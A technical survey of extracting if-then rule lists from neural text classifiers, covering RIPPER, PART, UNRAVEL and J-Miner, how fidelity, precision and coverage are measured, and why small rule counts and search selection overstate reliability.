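According to the counts that Sushil and colleagues printed beside their rules, the newsgroup network assigned 331 of the 1,579 test posts to space, 407 to medicine, 411 to electronics and 430 to cryptography. A single list for all four topics would have had rules for space, medicine and electronics, and then "else cryptography". Cryptography would have been the default only because it had 19 more posts than electronics, and a reader would have learned nothing about which words lead the network to it.

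Training one class against the rest avoids this. Sushil and colleagues ran RIPPER four times, each time with one topic as the positive class and the other three merged into "others". Each topic is then in the minority (even cryptography has only 430 posts against 1,149), so RIPPER writes rules for the topic and makes "others" the default. This doesn't work for a class that holds more than half of the documents. If the network classifies 60% of reviews as favourable, for example, RIPPER will write rules only for the unfavourable ones. Sushil and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for such cases and for data sets with a single class.

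### Rules from partial decision trees

PART avoids the problem by taking each rule from a small decision tree. Frank and Witten presented it in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization* (1998) as a simpler alternative to RIPPER that needs no final optimisation stage. They object mainly that RIPPER's approach prunes a rule before checking what else is in the data, which they call hasty generalisation.

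Their example has two yes-or-no attributes, *a* and *b*, and 110 pruning examples, of which 96 are positive. The rule "if *a*, then positive" is wrong on 5 of the 35 examples it covers, or 14.3%. Removing its condition leaves an empty rule, which labels everything positive and is wrong on 14 of the 110, or 12.7%. A learner that prunes by error rate will therefore choose the empty rule, as will RIPPER, which scores it 0.75 against 0.71 for the original. Because the empty rule covers every remaining example, the learner never finds that cases with neither *a* nor *b* are negative.

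To make one rule, PART chooses a test that splits the documents into groups, then splits the least mixed group further. It repeats this until a group needs no more splitting and becomes a leaf, which predicts a single class. Once all the groups under a split are leaves, PART compares the split's estimated error with that of a single merged leaf, and merges the groups if the single leaf does no worse. The first time it keeps a split after this comparison, PART stops building the tree and leaves the other branches unexplored. It turns the path to the finished leaf that covers the most documents into a rule and discards the tree. Then it removes the covered documents and builds another tree from the rest.

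PART was significantly more accurate than RIPPER on 14 of 34 standard data sets and significantly less accurate on 6. None was a text collection, and the targets were true labels rather than a network's predictions, so the result shows only that PART is a competent learner. PART's leaves can predict either class, and this difference from RIPPER is more useful for explaining a two-class network. UNRAVEL's lists include rules for both septic and non-septic records.

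*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* also claims that a reader can understand PART's rules independently of their order. This seems to conflict with how PART works, because each rule after the first describes only the documents that earlier rules did not cover. The paper's explanation of its second sepsis rule itself depends on the order. The rule requires *urinary tract* to be absent but has no condition on *infection*, which the researchers attribute to the previous rule having already covered many of the records that mention infection.

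### Fifty seeds and one chosen list

The newsgroup network was trained for 50 passes through its training posts, with another 60 posts per topic set aside for tuning. The rules were then learned using the network's predictions on the test posts as targets.

RIPPER's output depended heavily on its settings. The random seed determines which posts go into the growing set and which into the pruning set. With a few hundred positives per topic, a different split can change the first rule and therefore every rule after it. Sushil and colleagues used 50 seeds and varied the minimum number of posts that a rule must cover correctly, from 2 up to the number of posts in the class. They measured each run's fidelity, or how well the rules reproduce the network's predictions, as an F-score. Its standard deviation across runs was about 10 percentage points for space, 14 for cryptography, 17 for electronics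 and 18 for medicine.

These figures probably overstate the effect of chance. When the minimum is close to the size of the class, a single rule has to cover almost every post in it, and no word or short combination of words is likely to do that. Runs with such settings would end with few rules or none, and their poor scores would widen the spread. The paper doesn't report scores for different seeds at one fixed minimum, which would separate the effect of chance from the effect of the minimum.

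For each topic, Sushil and colleagues kept the list with the highest fidelity, and the chosen lists had an average fidelity of 0.80. They chose the best list because an odd-looking rule from a poor run could result from either RIPPER or the network, and a closer fit makes RIPPER a less likely cause. They also did not intend to apply the rules to other data.

That is a fair defence if the lists are only meant to summarise the network's decisions on these 1,579 posts, but it doesn't make 0.80 an estimate of how well the rules would match the network's predictions on new posts. RIPPER learned the rules from the test predictions, and Sushil and colleagues then chose among the runs by their scores on those same predictions. The pruning set doesn't provide an independent check, because RIPPER used it to shape the rules and the final score included it. When scores vary this much between runs, the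 best one is probably due partly to luck. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much, but scoring the chosen lists on a fresh batch of posts would have settled it with little extra work.

### Rules that have to work on new documents

UNRAVEL changed this part of the procedure by having PART learn its rules from the network's predictions on the training documents. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* argues that a global explanation shouldn't require access to the test documents in advance, since the network itself applies to them only what it learned in training. The researchers choose PART's settings by fidelity on separate validation documents, and report fidelity on test documents that were not used to learn the rules or choose the settings.

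They split the 70,000 artificial sepsis records 80-10-10 into training, validation and test sets. As a baseline, they gave the rule learner only the presence or absence of the most frequent skipgrams, without information from the network's gradients. The table gives fidelity as a percentage F-score averaged over the two classes, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Network | Presence of frequent skipgrams | UNRAVEL, skipgrams | UNRAVEL, single words |
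|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, 100-number embeddings | 75.65 (63) | 98.90 (32) | 98.83 (23) |
| 100 hidden units, 50-number embeddings | 77.67 (60) | 99.46 (13) | 99.51 (18) |
| 50 hidden units, 100-number embeddings | 83.19 (26) | 99.97 (2) | 99.97 (2) |
| 50 hidden units, 50-number embeddings | 84.30 (46) | 98.24 (49) | 97.22 (51) |

The paper describes the baseline as nearly 15% less faithful, but the gap is between 14 and 23 points. It also describes the baseline's lists as more complex, which is true for the first three networks, but UNRAVEL needed three more rules than the baseline for the last one.

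The rules score this high on unseen records, so they didn't merely memorise their training data, but it is still unclear why the gradients help so much. UNRAVEL differs from the baseline in choosing skipgrams by importance instead of frequency, and in recording each one at one of five levels instead of as present or absent. Those levels may also contain information about the network's prediction, on new records as much as on old ones. Testing a baseline with UNRAVEL's own 5,000 skipgrams, recorded only as present or absent, would show how much of the gap comes from choosing better phrases.

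Real hospital records are a harder test. In one experiment, a network predicted from the last discharge note of each of 58,028 patients whether the patient had sepsis. About 10% did. UNRAVEL reproduced the network's predictions with 97.9% fidelity using 16 rules, while the baseline reached 61.7% with 825 rules. The baseline's rules achieved very little, since a list that never predicted sepsis would score close to 50% on this measure.

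UNRAVEL's rules also show where the network used a shortcut. The first rule assigns a note to the septic class if the skipgram "sepsis major surgical" pushes strongly towards that class, and it is correct for all 209 training notes it covers. The next requires "complaint : sepsis" to be absent and "chief hypotension major" to push strongly towards sepsis. These phrases look like parts of a form in which the chief complaint is followed by a heading for major surgical procedures. If so, the network partly relied on a field where a doctor had already written the diagnosis. About 70% of the septic patients' discharge notes mention sepsis outright, compared with 13% of the others. The researchers suggest removing such mentions before training another network, so the rule list helps to find leaked labels even if some of its fidelity comes from them.

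The network was weak at finding sepsis, with an F-score of only 0.41 for the septic class. Because the 16 rules have high fidelity to the network, anyone who used them to screen patients would repeat its errors.

The other experiment left out discharge, social work, rehabilitation and nutrition notes, and used the last remaining note for each of 52,691 patients. Only 17% of the septic patients' notes mentioned sepsis. The network's F-score for the septic class fell to 0.27, UNRAVEL's fidelity fell to 77.3%, and the list grew to 196 rules. On film reviews, fidelity was 80.2% with 87 rules. These results are some evidence that a leak alone doesn't produce high fidelity, because both experiments used the same kind of gradient levels as the others. But a leak can only work through skipgrams that the document contains, and UNRAVEL keeps 5,000 for the whole collection, so a one-sentence review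 may contain very few of them. The longer lists fit both this explanation and the researchers' own, which is that more complex classifiers are harder to describe.

### Recent extractions

The same general method is still used. Iqbal and Howe (2026), in *Rule Extraction from Fake News Classifiers*, compared neural networks with other machine-learning methods on a fake-news data set with 12,569 features, and extracted rules from the trained classifiers. Their approach is pedagogical, so it uses no weights or gradients. This keeps the classifier's prediction out of the rules' conditions, as long as the features describe only the text. They also built a model from Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and tested how well it worked on a reduced set of features.

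Reducing the features matters a great deal for a method like this because it limits the number of possible inputs. Any classifier with only yes-or-no inputs and two classes is a Boolean function, so with few enough inputs one could run it on every combination and write down exact rules, with no training texts at all. Twenty features allow 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can run through easily, but for 12,569 features the number of combinations has 3,784 digits. However, a rule model over a reduced set of features can't show any influence of the words left out. Iqbal and Howe also ask whether the classifiers need all 12,569 dimensions. If a classifier does just as well with a small vocabulary, retraining it on that vocabulary would make its rules easier to extract, though they would then describe the retrained classifier and not the original.

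Other methods read rules directly from the weights instead of learning them from predictions. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracted "at least *m* of these *n* conditions" rules from one layer at a time, and found that some layers were far easier to describe than others. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) presents a network designed for this kind of extraction. As with Craven's toy network, the search is for sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than a threshold. But TELL is monotonic, so switching on another input never brings the total back below the threshold, and the search can sort the weights and skip most combinations. The resulting rules don't depend on a sample of documents, but the design has to be chosen before training, so it doesn't help explain a text classifier that already exists.

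## Measuring precision, coverage and fidelity

Sushil and colleagues report two counts for every rule in the newsgroup lists and one score, 0.80, for all four lists together. These figures measure different things. A rule can be right about every post it covers but cover very few, and a list can agree with the network on most posts without containing any useful rules.

### The definitions

A rule printed with *a*/*b* covers *b* documents, and the network assigns *a* of them to the rule's class. In an ordered list, *b* counts only the documents that reach the rule, meaning those that matched no earlier rule. With *N* documents in total, the measures for one rule are

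```
support   = b
coverage  = b / N
precision = a / b
```

The rule "circuit = 1" has the counts 32/32, so it has a support of 32, a coverage of 32/1,579 (2.0%) and a precision of 1. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "coverage" for the count rather than the fraction. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) calls precision "confidence" and leaves it undefined for a rule that covers no test cases. Coverage and precision are measured here on real documents, whereas some methods that explain single predictions estimate precision on altered copies of one document.

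Scoring a whole list for one class requires adding up the counts of all the rules that predict the class. The totals are *A* and *B*, and *P* is the number of documents the network assigned to the class.

```
precision = A / B
recall    = A / P
F-score   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
          = 2A / (B + P)
```

Recall is the share of the network's decisions for the class that the rules reproduce. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

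The last two measures compare predictions over all the documents:

```
agreement     = documents where rules and network predict the same class / N
task accuracy = documents where the prediction matches the true label / N
```

Fidelity can mean either agreement with the network's predictions or an F-score computed against them, so a paper has to specify which it used. Task accuracy can describe the network or the rules, and neither determines the other. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) includes an example in which a network predicts from medical measurements whether a patient has diabetes. The network correctly classified 79% of the training patients, and 22 extracted rules agreed with its predictions 91% of the time. If both figures refer to the same patients, the rules' accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if the network was right in every disagreement, to 88%, if the rules were.

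### The electronics list, rule by rule

The table gives all fifteen rules for electronics in order, with the two longest shortened. The last column shows the share of the network's 411 electronics posts correctly covered by the rules up to that row.

| | Rule for electronics | *a*/*b* | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just = -1, use = 1 | 24/24 | 6% |
| 2 | circuit = 1 | 32/32 | 14% |
| 3 | just = -1, don = 1 | 11/11 | 16% |
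| 4 | used = 1, eight words absent | 36/43 | 25% |
| 5 | electronics = 1 | 17/18 | 29% |
| 6 | battery = 1 | 23/23 | 35% |
| 7 | radio = 1, shack = 1 | 9/9 | 37% |
| 8 | people = 0, thanks = 1, advance = 1 | 12/14 | 40% |
| 9 | signal = 1 | 13/15 | 43% |
| 10 | people = 0, company = 1, just = 0 | 13/18 | 46% |
| 11 | pc = 1 | 16/19 | 50% |
| 12 | use = 1, nine words absent | 29/33 | 57% |
| 13 | appreciated = 1, time = 0 | 11/16 | 60% |
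| 14 | voltage = 1 | 8/8 | 62% |
| 15 | program = -1 | 10/15 | 64% |
| | else others | 1,134/1,281 | |

Together the rules cover 298 posts and classify 264 of them correctly, a precision of 89%. Precision falls further down the list, from 95% for the first seven rules (152 of 160 posts) to 81% for the other eight (112 of 138).

The default rule assigns the remaining 1,281 posts to "others". The network had put 147 of these in electronics, so its total for the class is 264 + 147 = 411. Recall is 264/411, or 0.64, and the F-score is 2 × 264 / (298 + 411), or 0.745, which the paper reports as 0.75.

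Agreement looks much better, with the rules and the network agreeing on 264 electronics posts and 1,134 others, or 88.5% of all posts. But the network put only 411 of the 1,579 posts in electronics, so a list with no rules that labels every post "others" would agree with it on 74.0%. The fifteen rules cut the number of disagreements from 411 to 181. Readers can't see the size of this gain from the 88.5% alone.

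### What the default rule leaves unexplained

Sushil and colleagues conclude from the high precision that the rules RIPPER finds are reliable. But RIPPER found no rule for over a third of the network's electronics decisions, and precision doesn't measure this gap. The other three rule lists also have such a gap, which can be calculated from their printed counts.

| Topic | Rules | *A*/*B* | Precision | Recall | F-score | Network's posts left to "else" | Agreement | Always "others" |
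|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 20 | 271/274 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.896 | 60 of 331 (18%) | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Medicine | 19 | 277/295 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.789 | 130 of 407 (32%) | 90.6% | 74.2% |
| Electronics | 15 | 264/298 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.745 | 147 of 411 (36%) | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| Cryptography | 11 | 260/268 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.745 | 170 of 430 (40%) | 88.7% | 72.8% |

The four F-scores average 0.794, but rounding each score first gives the paper's figure of 0.80. The paper also reports a recall of 0.61 for cryptography, slightly higher than the 0.605 calculated from the counts.

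The network assigns each post to exactly one topic, so the posts left to "else" can be added up across the four lists. For 507 of the 1,579 posts, or nearly a third, no rule leads to the topic that the network chose. The gap between precision and recall is clearest for cryptography, where the eleven rules make only eight mistakes but miss two fifths of the posts that the network assigned to the topic.

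Rules about single words have low coverage partly because most words occur in few documents. Ramon and colleagues make this point about both text and records of behaviour, such as the pages people "like" on Facebook. In one such data set, users had liked an average of 170 pages out of 55,814, so a rule about any one page applies to very few people. Ramon and colleagues therefore group related words or pages into "metafeatures" and write the conditions about groups. They found that these rules matched the classifier better than rules about single words or pages. However, the conditions are less specific, because a reader learns that a post uses words from some group but not which word mattered.

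### Agreement and F-score can point in opposite directions

Agreement is a poor measure of fidelity when the class of interest is rare. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool that measures fidelity this way, acknowledges the problem for imbalanced data and for cases where some mistakes are more serious than others. For one task in their study, Ramon and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out posts about atheism, which make up 4.24% of the full 20 Newsgroups collection. A logistic regression model, which adds up a weight for each word, had nearly equal precision and recall (both about 60%) on the true labels, so it must have assigned about as many posts to atheism as there really were. A surrogate that never predicted atheism would therefore agree with the model on almost 96% of posts, even though its recall for atheism would be zero. Ramon and colleagues suggest the F-score as a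 better measure of fidelity when the predicted classes are unequal in size.

The F-score can also be higher than agreement. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) reports both measures for rules that describe how a language model judges harmful content. A baseline method had an agreement of 0.34 and an F-score of 0.15 on one data set, and an agreement of 0.61 and an F-score of 0.75 on another. The F-score doesn't count documents that both the rules and the model leave out of the class, so it tends to be lower than agreement when the class is rare and can be higher when the class is common.

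This affects the choice of rules as well as their scores. Adding a rule to the end of a list raises agreement only if the rule is right more than half the time. By the formula above, it raises the F-score if the rule's precision is more than half the current F-score, which for electronics means above 0.37. Suppose a sixteenth electronics rule covered ten posts and was right about four. The F-score would rise from 0.7447 to 0.7455, while the number of posts on which rules and network agree would fall from 1,398 to 1,396. Choosing the list with the highest F-score, as Sushil and colleagues did, could therefore include rules that are wrong more often than right. None of their published rules is that bad, probably because RIPPER's stopping test excludes most such rules.

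The average also depends on which classes it includes. The 0.80 is the average F-score of the four topics and leaves out the "others" class of each list. In the electronics list, "others" has an F-score of 0.93, so including it would raise that list's average from 0.745 to 0.835. The later fidelity figures for UNRAVEL average over both classes. The rise from 0.80 in 2018 to 0.98 or more on some data in 2020 is therefore partly due to this change in averaging, though the networks and documents also differed.

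### Counts that hold only in order

"encryption = 1 (23/23)" means that *encryption* led to cryptography in 23 of the posts left over by the first three cryptography rules, though a reader will probably take it to mean 23 posts in all. Sushil and colleagues published a second set of lists for the same network and the same test posts, using the other method of choosing the 1,000 words. There the same rule, also in fourth place, has the counts 13/13, because the three rules before it are slightly different and cover different posts.

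Precision can change too. Take an invented list for film reviews, in which 100 reviews contain the word *good*:

```
if       not = 1 and good = 1    then negative   (20/20)
else if  good = 1                then positive   (78/80)
else                                  ...
```

Applied on its own, the second rule covers all 100 reviews and is right on 78 of them. Its precision drops from 0.98 to 0.78 because it now also covers the 20 reviews containing *not*, which the network called negative. Anyone who copied the rule out of the list would get noticeably worse results than the printed counts suggest.

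All the rules in a newsgroup list predict the same topic, so it is possible to calculate limits on a rule's precision when it is read alone. Read this way, a rule covers its own *b* posts plus an unknown number of those that earlier rules had taken. At worst, it also covers all the posts that the earlier rules got wrong and none that they got right. At best, the reverse is true.

| Rule | Counts in order | Earlier rules | Possible counts alone |
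|---|---|---|---|
| circuit = 1 | 32/32 | 24/24 | 32/32 to 56/56 |
| electronics = 1 | 17/18 | 103/110 | 17/25 to 120/121 |
| program = -1 | 10/15 | 254/283 | 10/44 to 264/269 |

Nothing can go wrong with the *circuit* rule, because the one rule before it made no mistakes. For *electronics* the second set of lists narrows the range a good deal. There the rule has the counts 24/25, and the three rules before it made no mistakes either. So on its own it has exactly one exception and is right about at least 24 posts, for a precision of at least 0.96. With *program*, precision alone could be anything from 0.23 to 0.98, and the printed 10/15 gives little idea of which. (All of these counts are for signs, which depend partly on the network's prediction. A search for every post that merely contains *circuit* might turn up exceptions.)

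Anyone with the posts and the network could count every rule on every post in one pass through the table, so they wouldn't need limits. Unordered rules require this count anyway. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) measures fidelity separately on the subset of cases each rule covers, treating each rule as an independent classifier. For an ordered list, both counts are useful. Counting a rule in its place in the order shows what it contributes to the list, and counting it on its own shows whether it is true as a reader would naturally understand it.

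### How little a 3/3 rule shows

The space rule "idea = 1 and probably = -1" has the counts 3/3, and the first electronics rule has 24/24, so both have a precision of 1. If the lists are only a record of what the network did with these 1,579 posts, the difference in counts doesn't affect how precise the rules are. But most readers want to know how a rule would do on other posts of the same kind, and 24/24 is much stronger evidence of high precision there than 3/3.

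A confidence interval gives the range of true precisions that the counts leave plausible. The "exact" interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is easy to work out when a rule has no exceptions. Its lower end is the precision at which a run of *b* correct posts would happen only 2.5% of the time:

```
lower end = 0.025^(1/b)
```

If a rule is right on all three posts it matches, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its precision is 0.29, because a rule that is right 29% of the time would get all three right with a probability of about 0.025 (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29). If a rule is right on all 24 posts it matches, the lower end is 0.86.

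The formula usually taught for such intervals adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*b*) from the observed precision *p*. This term is zero when *p* is 1, so the formula would put the true precision of the 3/3 rule at exactly 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the formula is unreliable even with a lot of data. When the true proportion is 0.005, its 95% interval contains that proportion only 79.2% of the time with 592 observations, and the same is true for a rule that is right 99.5% of the time. For 40 observations or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. They don't recommend the exact interval, which tends to be too wide, but that is acceptable in a warning about small counts.

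A simpler correction adds imaginary documents to the counts. Laplace's estimate adds one document that the rule gets right and one that it gets wrong, giving (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 2). Weka's version of RIPPER uses the same formula for pruning.

| Counts | Precision | Laplace estimate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 29–100% | 44–100% |
| 24/24 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 86–100% | 86–100% |
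| 17/18 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 73–100% | 74–99% |
| 36/43 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 69–93% | 70–92% |
| 10/15 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 38–88% | 42–85% |

By plain precision, the 3/3 rule ranks well above the long electronics rule with seven exceptions. Laplace's estimate puts the long rule narrowly ahead, at 0.82 against 0.80. The order depends on the correction, however. Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2006), in *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, work with a more general formula, the *m*-estimate:

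```
(a + m × prior) / (b + m)
```

Here the prior is the share of all documents that belong to the class, and *m* is the number of imaginary documents. Laplace's estimate is the case where *m* is 2 and the prior is one half. One half is high for the space class, since the network put only 21% of the posts there. With the real shares as priors and *m* still at 2, the estimate for the 3/3 rule falls to 0.68 and the estimate for the 36/43 rule only to 0.81. With *m* at 10, the estimates are 0.39 and 0.73. There is no single correct value of *m*, so the estimate is better for ranking rules than for stating how often a rule is right.

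All of these calculations treat posts as independent, but newsgroup posts often aren't. If the 13 posts behind the rule "photography = 1, therefore medicine" come from one discussion, they are closer to one observation than to thirteen.

### Why the best rule looks better than it is

The intervals also assume that the rule was chosen before anyone looked at the posts. But RIPPER compared thousands of conditions on these same posts and kept the ones that scored well, and the published lists are the best of many such runs. Among so many candidates, some will have high counts by luck, and the search will tend to select those.

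Možina and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data, for which they could know each rule's true precision. They made 300 data sets, each with ten yes-or-no attributes, five of them unrelated to the class. They set the true probability of the class for every combination of the other five, then drew the classes of 1,024 examples at random from those probabilities. They searched each data set for the rule with the highest precision and always found one with an observed precision of 100%. The true precision of these rules averaged 68%, and the observed precision had no correlation with it.

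The *m*-estimate helped somewhat. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true precisions was 0.54 with *m* at 2 and 0.70 with *m* at 50. Možina and colleagues considered this only a partial fix, because the formula doesn't account for how many rules the search tried. The estimates remained too high for the poorer rules and became too low for the better ones.

Their own correction estimates how good a rule the same search would find by chance. They shuffle the classes among the examples, run the search, record the best rule's score, and repeat this many times. In their worked example, half of the 20 examples belong to the class, and a two-condition rule covers 10 examples and is right about 8 of them. A relationship this strong would turn up by chance in about 0.6% of cases for a rule chosen in advance, but in about 9% for the best rule found by a search. Recalculating the rule's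 accuracy from the 9% figure lowers the estimate from 8 correct out of 10 to about 6.9.

A rough calculation shows which newsgroup rules this problem is most likely to affect. The network put 21% of the posts in space, so three posts picked at random all belong to space about 9 times in 1,000. A learner with 1,000 words to combine will find many combinations that match just three posts, and some of these will be 3/3 by luck. For a 24/24 rule in electronics, the corresponding chance is about 1 in 100 trillion. Luck in the search can't explain that rule, although its "just = -1" condition could still succeed because of the way the signs encode the prediction.

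Computing the counts on fresh documents removes the problem, provided that nobody then uses those counts to choose among rules. The fresh collection has to be large, because a rule that covers 3 posts in 1,579 would cover only about 30 in 16,000, and with fewer covered posts than that, the new count would be nearly as uninformative as the old one. Like the newsgroup study, *CORTEX* (2025) fits explanation rules on test data, comparing six rule methods trained on the test set of each collection.

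### What a usable report shows

A report on a rule list should start with the number of rules, because fidelity means little without it. More rules don't guarantee higher fidelity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which studies networks that classify the points of a graph, compares two extraction methods on the Cora dataset. One reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, and the other reached 78.6% with 318. The paper also gives the average number of conditions per rule and the share of test cases each rule covers. An average length can mislead. The electronics rules have 2.7 conditions on average, but two of them have nine and ten conditions and account for 65 of the 264 correct posts.

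For the list as a whole, the reader needs the recall for each class, the share of the class that falls to the default rule, and the agreement that a list with no rules would reach. For each rule, the report should give *a*/*b* on documents not used to learn or choose the rules, once with the rule applied in its place in the list and once with it applied alone. Mozolewski and colleagues penalise rules that cover less than 1% of the test cases. A report could mark such rules instead of dropping them. In the newsgroup lists, it would mark 6 of the 15 rules for electronics and 16 of the 20 for space.

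RuleMatrix, the tool named in the title of Ming and colleagues' paper, displays several of these figures at once. Each row is a rule and each column a feature, so readers can scan a column to find every rule that uses that feature. A vertical band on the left shows the cases that no rule has matched yet. At each rule, a branch leaves the band, with a width proportional to the number of cases the rule matches, and the band narrows until the remaining cases reach the default. This makes the order of the rules hard to overlook. Users can hide rules with low support or low confidence, which the tool combines into a collapsed row so that they are still counted.

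Each rule has two displays to its right. The first shows the rule's fidelity on the cases it covers, as a number in a circle that is green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80%, and red below 50%. The second is a bar showing the network's predictions for those cases, with stripes where the network got the true label wrong. Users can switch the bar between training and test data. Having separate displays lets a reader distinguish a rule that misdescribes the network from one that correctly describes a mistake the network makes.

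The circle alone would be misleading for the electronics list. It would show the default rule in green, since "others" is right for 1,134 of its 1,281 posts, and it would show a rule that is right for 3 of 3 posts in the same green as one that is right for 24 of 24. The bar and the band would make these differences visible. The 147 missed posts would appear in the default row in the colour for electronics, and a rule that takes only three posts would have a branch too thin to notice.

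Ming and colleagues tested the display on nine people, most of them graduate students in computer science, with a list of 20 rules for the diabetes task. Each person had to pick the rule that most reliably represented the network, and the rule with the largest support, twice each. The group gave 17 correct answers out of 18 for each kind of question. So people can read the figures after a short tutorial, although the test didn't include the doctors and other experts the tool is meant for. The researchers had checked the display's readability only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. A list of rules for text would become hard to read sooner than its length suggests, because each word needs its own column in the matrix. The fifteen electronics rules use 31 different words, and 27 of these occur in only one rule, so most columns would have a single entry.

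## Rules over the network's internal states

The newsgroup network takes word weights as its input, so rules about words suit it. Many current classifiers are instead made by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a network that has already learned to predict the next word of a text and training it further on labelled examples. Such a classifier can recognise an insult in hundreds of wordings, including misspellings and phrases in which no single word is rude, but a rule about one word will match only a few of them.

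*J-Miner* reports that short word rules do badly at reproducing a text classifier's predictions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, on six two-class tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality of sentences, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity in online comments and sarcasm in headlines. For each classifier, they took the 16 words whose presence best separated its two predicted classes and fitted a weighted sum of those words to its predictions. On test texts, the sums agreed with the classifiers 71.7% of the time on average. For toxicity, agreement was 61.0%, compared with 57.2% for always predicting the more common class.

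Some of this failure comes from the limits of the test. The researchers considered only words that occur in at least 3% of texts, which excludes most insults, and allowed only sixteen words. Allowing 32 words brought agreement on spam to 94.0%, but on tweets, reviews and toxic comments it stayed between 57.3% and 74.7%. A list of hundreds of word rules, which they did not try, might match the classifiers much better, though few people would read it.

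### From hidden states to named variables

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates a token's hidden state using the tokens before it, so the hidden state for *dark* can reflect whether the comment is about a room or a person. J-Miner turns hidden states into internal variables, which are yes-or-no values that can replace words as conditions in a rule.

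The first step is to translate a hidden state into words. At the final layer the model does this itself, multiplying the state by a matrix *U* to give every token in its vocabulary a score. States in the middle layers are arranged differently, so J-Miner converts them first, with a technique called the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026:

```
scores = U · Norm( J · h )
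```

Here *h* is the hidden state for one token at one layer, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The matrix *J* describes how a small change to the state at that layer alters the final layer's states, for the same token and all later ones. The researchers averaged *J* over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, so it doesn't depend on the classification data.

For each token of the text, J-Miner reads the last ten of the model's 24 layers and keeps the three highest-scoring words at each layer. A comment of 40 tokens therefore gives 40 × 10 × 3 = 1,200 readings. J-Miner discards class names and words from the instructions. Any other word that appears at least once in these readings counts as active for that text. The result is a table like the one for word presence, with a row for each text and a 1 or 0 for each word.

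Next comes a ranking. J-Miner drops names that are active in fewer than 3% of texts, and compares how often each remaining name is active in the two predicted classes:

```
gap = | share active in class 1 − share active in class 0 |
```

Suppose the classifier labels 100 comments toxic and 100 harmless, and *hate* is active in 70 of the toxic comments and 20 of the harmless ones. The gap is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The rule "if *hate* is active, the comment is toxic" matches the classifier on 70 toxic and 80 harmless comments, or 75% of the total. When the classes are the same size, the best rule on a single variable matches the classifier on a fraction of comments equal to 0.5 plus half the gap, so ranking by the gap puts the best single conditions first.

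J-Miner then keeps the top *K* names, usually 16 out of several hundred or several thousand. It ranks each name separately, so it doesn't lower a name's rank for being nearly always active together with another. This did little harm when *K* was 2, the one case where the researchers could check it fully. The ranked pairs agreed with the classifiers on 81.1% of test texts, compared with 82.1% for the pairs picked by an exhaustive search.

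### A Boolean rule or a scorecard

J-Miner fits two kinds of model to the chosen variables, with the classifier's predictions as the target. One is a Boolean rule, which joins at most five conditions by "and" and "or", each requiring a variable to be active or inactive. An invented example for sentiment is

```
(amazing or happy) and not bad and not worse and not dead
```

The prediction is positive if this holds and negative otherwise. This is easy to rewrite as a rule list with one rule for *amazing*, another for *happy* and a default rule that predicts negative.

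The other kind is a scorecard, fitted by logistic regression. Each variable has a positive or negative weight, and the prediction depends on whether the weights of the active variables, plus a constant, add up to more than zero. A scorecard is not an if-then rule, because a reader has to do the sum to learn what any of the 65,536 combinations of sixteen variables leads to. Craven's toy network, with five weighted inputs and a threshold, was also a scorecard, and the point of extracting rules from it was to save people from doing that sum. The *J-Miner* paper uses "rule" for both kinds, and its headline figure of 88.8% comes from the scorecard.

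The table gives fidelity on the test texts, measured as agreement with the classifier.

| Task | Commoner class | 16 words | 1 variable | Boolean rule | Scorecard, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Tweet sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
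| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

The Boolean rules average less than three points below the scorecards, a small loss for rules a person can read at a glance. The results are weaker for sarcasm than for most tasks, as the Boolean rule beats sixteen words by only three points. With its limit raised to 64 variables, the sarcasm scorecard reaches 82.8%. The advantage over words can also be slight in tasks with more than two classes. On a three-way hate-speech task, the Boolean rules reached 67.3%, the scorecard 66.0% and the words 65.3%.

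Equal budgets also don't make the comparison with words fully even. Checking whether a comment contains *hate* takes one text search, but checking whether the variable *hate* is active requires running most of a large network. The network has therefore done the difficult work of interpreting the text in context before the rule is applied. A rule over internal variables describes how the classifier gets from those variables to a classification, but doesn't explain how it computes them from the text.

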